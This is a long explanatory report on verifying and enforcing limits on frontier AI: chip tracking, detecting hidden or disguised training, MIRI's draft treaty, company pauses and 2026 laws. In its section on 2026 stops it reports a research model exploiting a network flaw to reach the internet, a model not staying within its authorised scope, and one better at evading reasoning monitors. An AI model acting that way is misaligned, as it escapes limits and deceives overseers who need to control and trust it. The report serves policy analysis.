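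A location check can help keep such a register accurate. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is doing, and it works only if the owner lets the chip answer.

Satellite images show buildings and their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling towers or water-cooled equipment, which is unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A thousand chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

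Electricity records have the same weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy power day and night. If investigators were looking for one hidden data centre among 10,000 customers that each use about a megawatt, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would give them about 500 false leads to check. A state may also be able to generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some warships.

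The second premise therefore holds for sites with at least about 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. That figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that investigators could not rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. As the computing needed for a violation falls, the paper expects the search for hidden chips to fail before the other tasks an agreement would involve.

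### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

The owner of a data centre known to inspectors may claim that its chips are used only to answer customers' questions. Training uses the same hardware, so inspectors can't verify that claim from the building and its equipment alone.

Power meters can help detect training because the chips repeat the same cycle in step with one another, so their combined power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips detected most disguised training runs within a day. The most effective disguise the researchers found nearly doubled the computing needed.

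Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a trained model. An agreement could therefore limit the speed of the connections between small groups of chips, so that they could serve customers but not easily train a large model together. This limit becomes less effective as engineers learn to train over slower connections.

These methods can show that someone is training a model, but not which model or on what data. If an agreement permits some training, inspectors need to know more.

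#### Shavit's scheme

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way to check the content of training runs without giving inspectors a company's secrets. (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model.) The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. A fingerprint is a short code that practically no other set of weights would produce.
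2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether they get nearly the same result.

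Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, but a sample can be enough. If a transcript has 1,000 stretches and 50 are false, repeating 60 at random has about a 95% chance of including a false one and takes 6% of the original computing. The inspectors would do this on isolated computers that both sides trust, so that they never see the data.

Inspectors don't have to visit every chip either. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the forbidden run, and p is the chance of detection they want, the number of chips to inspect is

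n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them for a month. If each chip in use records a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those 1,000 will hold at least one. The share of all the owner's chips that hold a fingerprint, q, is then about 0.0095, and inspectors need to check about 240 chips at random for a 90% chance of finding evidence. If the owner used 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to check only 24.

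Shavit extends this to a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ operations would raise the number to about 2,300.

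The transcript is the weakest part of the scheme. Nobody has proved that a developer with plenty of computing power would be unable to forge a convincing one, and researchers have already defeated early methods of checking transcripts. Shavit presents this as an open problem. Many older chips also lack the hardware for trustworthy logging. Some owners use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors can reliably recognise that work. Shavit's guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor.

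### Finding it in time

At a known site, a power meter could trigger an alert within a day. The inspections Shavit proposes are slower. His estimate allows a month after a training run ends to detect it, and by then the developer has the weights and can copy them unnoticed. Catching a run when it is a tenth complete would require about ten times as many inspections.

Timing is a bigger problem at hidden sites. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 50% chance of finding a given site in any one year. A 290-day training run would have a 42% chance of discovery before it finished, but a 29-day run would have only a 5% chance. If the owner first spent a year constructing the building and installing the chips, the chance of discovery before the shorter run finished would rise to 53%. Most of the warning would therefore come from the construction and the purchases. A state that secretly reused an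 existing building and chips it already owned would give much less warning.

### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper covers only rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

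Combining their assessment with those of the other surveys gives the following picture.

| Method | What it observes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who has each chip | Partly in use for export controls, with gaps for chips already sold |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Cooling equipment and steady, heavy power use | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts |
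| Security features in chips | Signed records of what a chip has run | Simple versions are common, but versions that can withstand a state need development |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Need design, manufacture and testing |
| Sensors in data centres | Power use and other physical signs of a chip's work | Early research results, but no tested system |
| Training transcripts with partial re-computation | Whether the declared run really took place | Research stage |
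| Inspections | Serial numbers, tampering and undeclared equipment | Familiar from arms control, but they need the host's consent |
| Informants, interviews and intelligence | What staff and officials know | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

The detection methods that work today mostly find buildings and people, while methods that would show what chips are computing need more development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks 20 mechanisms and places the ones a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and proof of training, at the research stage.

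Baker and colleagues are optimistic partly because one layer can catch violations that another misses. If each of six independent layers missed 30% of violations, fewer than one in a thousand would get past all six. But a state that controls the building, the staff and the supply of chips might defeat several layers in the same way, and the share of violations missed would then be much higher.

### Research leaves less to find

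Even a perfectly enforced limit on training would not stop progress, because researchers could find ways to do more with the permitted computing. Much of this research needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight of these chips can perform that many operations in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

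Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones are useful. That makes the later stages of research easier to detect, but by then the ideas already exist and their inventors may have shared them.

#### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal to restrict research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people at every mental task, and they expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. Their treaty draws on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, as did a 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, but theirs also covers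 research into better algorithms.

| Activity | Limit in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only with approved methods and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training below 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
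| Owning a connected cluster larger than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Declaring existing clusters | Within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |

The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a cluster that needed monitoring. An unmonitored cluster of that size could reach 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴.

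The ban would cover models that were already common when MIRI wrote the draft. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI chose a low threshold to allow for better algorithms, and describes all its figures as guesses. It would rather limit capability directly, but says nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

MIRI gives three reasons for also restricting research. First, as algorithms steadily improved, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, until even ordinary computers became dangerous. Second, progress can come suddenly, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of efficiency gains at once. Third, researchers might discover a different approach to AI that needs few chips, which would make limits on chips nearly useless.

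The draft would ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. It would allow narrower uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

#### How inspectors would look for research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such a ban. He expects informants and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. He suggests paying informants, as does the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial wrongdoing. At known AI companies, software could review code and experiment records and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious.

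Another of his proposals takes advantage of the need for large computers. A secret team might discover a better training method on a few chips and then want to use it in a monitored data centre, where inspectors would check the training code for unfamiliar methods. Capability tests could also give inspectors a reason to investigate, if a model did much better than its declared training could explain. That result would not be proof, because nobody can yet say precisely how capable a given amount of training should make a model.

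The number of people to watch may be manageable. MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

Automation would make detection harder. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that somebody reports it is 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people know about the project, the chance falls to 18%. Those systems could also run on unmonitored chips. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge for both a ban on research and limits on training.

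#### Objections to restricting research

The practical objection is that a ban would bind only those who obey it, while small secret groups carried on. MIRI can reply that a ban is worthwhile even if it only slows research. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of that pace, the same fall would take about 21 years. But nobody knows whether progress would slow in proportion to effort, and one lucky discovery could erase the delay. MIRI acknowledges that the draft has no political support at present.

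Scientific freedom is a more basic concern. Under some of Scher's proposals, researchers would submit their plans before starting work and their results before publishing, and inspectors would oversee monitoring software on the researchers' computers. MIRI concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but notes that American law already treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. That comparison works best for a narrow subject, and AI research can have broad uses. A more efficient way to train a neural network might help a hospital read scans as much as it helps a company build a frontier model. Scher leaves open which research a government should ban, so it is hard to judge how much useful work would stop.

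A third objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. The United States and China would start as the only members of its governing council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Governments could also use lists of AI researchers, and the tools for watching them, against political opponents. MIRI replies that the present course is worse because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but people who doubt that would have to accept surveillance to prevent a danger they consider speculative.

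The council must approve inspections of suspected violations by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates for this by letting each country use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

### Nuclear material and biological research

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the usual model for verifying limits on AI. The problem was similar, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities and checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. This is feasible largely because inspectors can measure the material. They can weigh plutonium, seal its container and check later whether any is missing.

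Chips resemble nuclear material in some ways. Few factories can make them, each chip has a serial number, and large numbers of them need conspicuous buildings. But the comparison fails over time because the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and better engineering hasn't reduced that to a few grams. Nuclear safeguards have also had failures, such as North Korea, which built a bomb after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then leaving it.

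AI research is more like biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work on the same organisms for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. A small laboratory can do either, and a living sample can grow from almost nothing, so there is no fixed stock to count. The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme despite joining it, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the proposed text.

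The Soviet case shows how little a ban can achieve without a way to check compliance. But a right to inspect isn't enough if nobody uses it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

### Where the United States and China stand

Any agreement on this scale would need both the United States and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

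The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

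As of December 2026, the US and China have announced plans for talks and warnings, but not for inspections or limits on training. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. But MIRI proposes starting with confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones later, so the incident channel could be a first step.

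The channel can carry a warning only if one government knows about an incident and chooses to report it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

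## What happens when a limit is crossed

A limit can fail because no one detects the crossing, because no rule requires a response, or because no one enforces the rule. Detection failed before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because, according to Constantin, it had underestimated what the model could do. With Astra, OpenAI noticed a possible crossing, and its own framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. But no government had ordered the slowdown, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily.

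### Four kinds of response

Developers usually respond to a crossing by strengthening safeguards. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers.

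OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would still have about a 60% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters and watches accounts for suspicious patterns.

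A developer can also restrict the release. At launch, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. This keeps a capability from most criminals but doesn't restrict the model's use inside the company, which is the main danger with a model that speeds up AI research.

A pause can cover anything from one risky kind of experiment to all training. The developer needs a way to impose it quickly. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A pause also needs a condition for ending it. If it ends on a set date, the developer may resume before it has fixed the problem, and if it ends when safeguards are adequate, somebody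 has to decide what counts as adequate.

The developer may instead have to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes using safety cases during training as well as before release. A safety case doesn't restrain the developer by itself, but if the developer publishes it, outsiders can challenge its weakest step.

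### Can a company hold itself to a limit?

There is a simple argument that a company will respect a capability limit it set for itself only while doing so means sacrificing little. The company judges whether its model has crossed the limit, it can rewrite the limit, and it loses ground to rivals if it stops development.

At OpenAI, the decision to release a model rests on judgement. An internal group reviews the evidence and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release, but OpenAI's leadership decides. Competition matters because a company that stops alone may lose its lead without removing the danger. For example, suppose two companies each have a model over a threshold and neither has adequate safeguards. Each company that continues creates a danger that lowers both companies' scores by 3 points. If only one continues, its lead also adds 4 points to its own score and takes 4 from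 the other's.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 0 | −7 |
| Company continues | 1 | −6 |

Each company is one point better off if it continues, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and end up at −6, although both would have been at 0 if they had stopped. They would stop if continuing carried a penalty of more than one point, or if they feared the danger enough. For example, if each company counted the danger as a loss of 5 points instead of 3, it would stop even if its rival continued.

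#### Anthropic drops its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's clause was much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

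A similar clause allows OpenAI to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because it worried that the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its third reason was that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

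Anthropic kept its existing protections and still promises at least the ASL-3 safeguards for models over its weapons thresholds. But it now presents security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing model weights as a recommendation for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and adds the stricter safeguards if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

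Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, unlike a report that concedes high risk and announces a release. In the two-company example, only a company that feared the danger more than it valued the lead would stop alone. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding.

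Still, they viewed the rewrite more favourably after studying it. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pledge and used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its model added. They think it is better for the company to admit that it won't pause alone and to publish more about the risks.

This defence is persuasive about honesty, but it largely supports the argument against self-imposed limits. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for rewriting its rule and acknowledged that the rule had discouraged it from declaring a crossing. The old policy had some effect, since Anthropic put considerable effort into building the ASL-3 protections under it. The company kept the protections it had already built but dropped the pledge to pause before it ever had to do so. Williams and Freund note that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could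 not meet its remaining promises.

### The stops that happened in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in the months after Anthropic's rewrite, which is evidence to the contrary, but only some of those stops came from a capability threshold.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Trigger | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Incident | Training resumed after two weeks, under stricter controls |
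| From 7 August | Work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Capability threshold | Work resumed in stages as it met the requirements |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both, along with a demand for better evidence of alignment | The run restarted on 28 August |
| From September | Public access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills | Capability threshold | Vetted users gained access gradually |
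| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident | Work resumed after 11 days |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behaviour in tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The causes of a slowdown are sometimes hard to separate. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's cyber results as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it attributed the two-week pause specifically to the break-in. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but some of its training stopped too.

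The threshold worked as intended in August, because OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI halted only work that didn't meet the new security requirements, and it began releasing Astra 27 days after announcing it.

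The broadest stop came after an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training used a flaw in how OpenAI's network looked up internet addresses to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It was responding to the model's behavior, and a less capable model that disregarded its limits in the same way might have prompted the same response.

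GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of poor behaviour. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its capabilities alone probably would not have prevented its release, since the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, crossed more of OpenAI's thresholds than any earlier release and still reached customers. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which cites OpenAI's own documents, GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical in cyber and High in biology, and was the first released model rated High for AI self-improvement. In some tests it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI judged that stronger safeguards made the release acceptable.

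OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of its lead.

A company will sometimes obey its own limit, as OpenAI did when it reached a verdict against its own interests and accepted delays. But the delays lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue. A halt of six months or more would be a much harder test.

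#### A delay without a trigger

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without any such trigger. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident or concern. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows the original starting date and only Anthropic will decide when the model is ready. The commentator still believes the company moved something, because its October filing ahead of selling shares to the public mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Securities law gives outsiders some reason to trust a listed company's account of a pause, but it doesn't determine when the company should pause.

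Withholding finished models may become more common. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Axios based its report on more than two dozen sources. Neither company had decided on a general halt, and Anthropic pointed out that a model kept in-house still carries risks.

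### What the law requires in December 2026

Unlike a company policy, a law can give someone outside the company the power to impose a penalty. The main American and European rules do this to very different degrees.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they owe | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Attorney General enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
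| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
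| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | The companies that signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditors | None, because the accord is voluntary |

Illinois has also followed California, with Senate Bill 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the approach these states share. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report defends this approach on the grounds that detailed rules could entrench bad methods if written too early and leave the public exposed if written too late. Some of the people who worked on the report now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the companies' reports, so they have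 experience of the subject but also an interest in it.

California's law requires a large developer to describe its capability thresholds and penalizes it for breaking its own framework, but does not specify the capability at which it must stop. Suppose one company promises to halt training when a model can attack a power grid without help, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both build such a model and continue training, the first has broken the law but the second may not have, although the danger is the same. This gives careful companies a reason to write vaguer promises. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

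A company's voluntary policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, can go beyond what the law requires, so breaking a promise that appears only in that policy isn't necessarily a breach of the legal framework. The law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply.

The fines are small compared with what is at stake for the companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November, about 81,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. In the two-company example, a penalty has to exceed what a company gains by continuing, so a $1 million fine would be far too low if a few months' lead is worth billions. Bad publicity and lawsuits could add to the cost.

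European fines could be large enough to matter, with a maximum of $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The code of practice still lets companies set much of the threshold themselves. Signatories define their own tiers of systemic risk, say which risks they will accept, and promise to proceed only if the risk meets those criteria. Companies that don't sign must show some other way of meeting the Act's duties. The Act applies mainly to models that reach the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

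### Should there be common minimum thresholds?

A common minimum threshold would require every developer to respond at the same level of capability, though any developer could act earlier. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now support some version of this. OpenAI has proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. WPXI reports that Anthropic's Amodei wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He still thinks halting AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

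Competition is a strong argument for a law that requires every developer to stop at the same point, because no developer would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying. The government can also set a penalty larger than the gain from continuing. A common threshold would prevent companies from moving their own as their models approach it, and would remove California's perverse incentive to make vague promises. Outsiders could compare companies by running the same test on each company's models.

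Opponents of a legal threshold can argue that lawmakers don't know where to set it. A law that named Cybench as its test, for example, would already need rewriting. This is a good reason to let a technical agency update the tests without new legislation, but a weaker reason to have no legal threshold, because companies already set their own thresholds using the same poor evidence.

A legal minimum can also weaken stricter policies. If the law adopted Anterola and colleagues' fivefold limit on the pace of AI progress, investors in a company with a stricter threshold might ask why it acted when the pace had only doubled. A federal law would do more harm if it also cancelled stricter state laws (preemption). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Amodei intends his principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards woefully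 inadequate, so a minimum that the leading companies could comfortably meet would not satisfy him.

Those companies would also have an advantage in drafting the rules. They have most of the test results and could favour thresholds that their safeguards already satisfy. Smaller developers might then have to buy expensive protections for a risk their models don't pose. A capability threshold reduces this problem more than a compute threshold does, as long as cheap tests can show that a weak model falls below it.

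A national threshold wouldn't bind foreign developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a three-month halt by every American company would use up a quarter to half of it. The US could accept that once or twice. A law providing for longer halts would require an agreement with China or a judgement that the danger at home was worse than losing the lead.

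The case for a common threshold is currently strongest for cyberattacks, because outside testers can run the same exercises on every company's models and make them harder as scores improve. No comparable test exists for biological weapons, but a law could still specify who must run the trials, how many participants they need, and which safeguards a developer must have in place while the result is "not ruled out".
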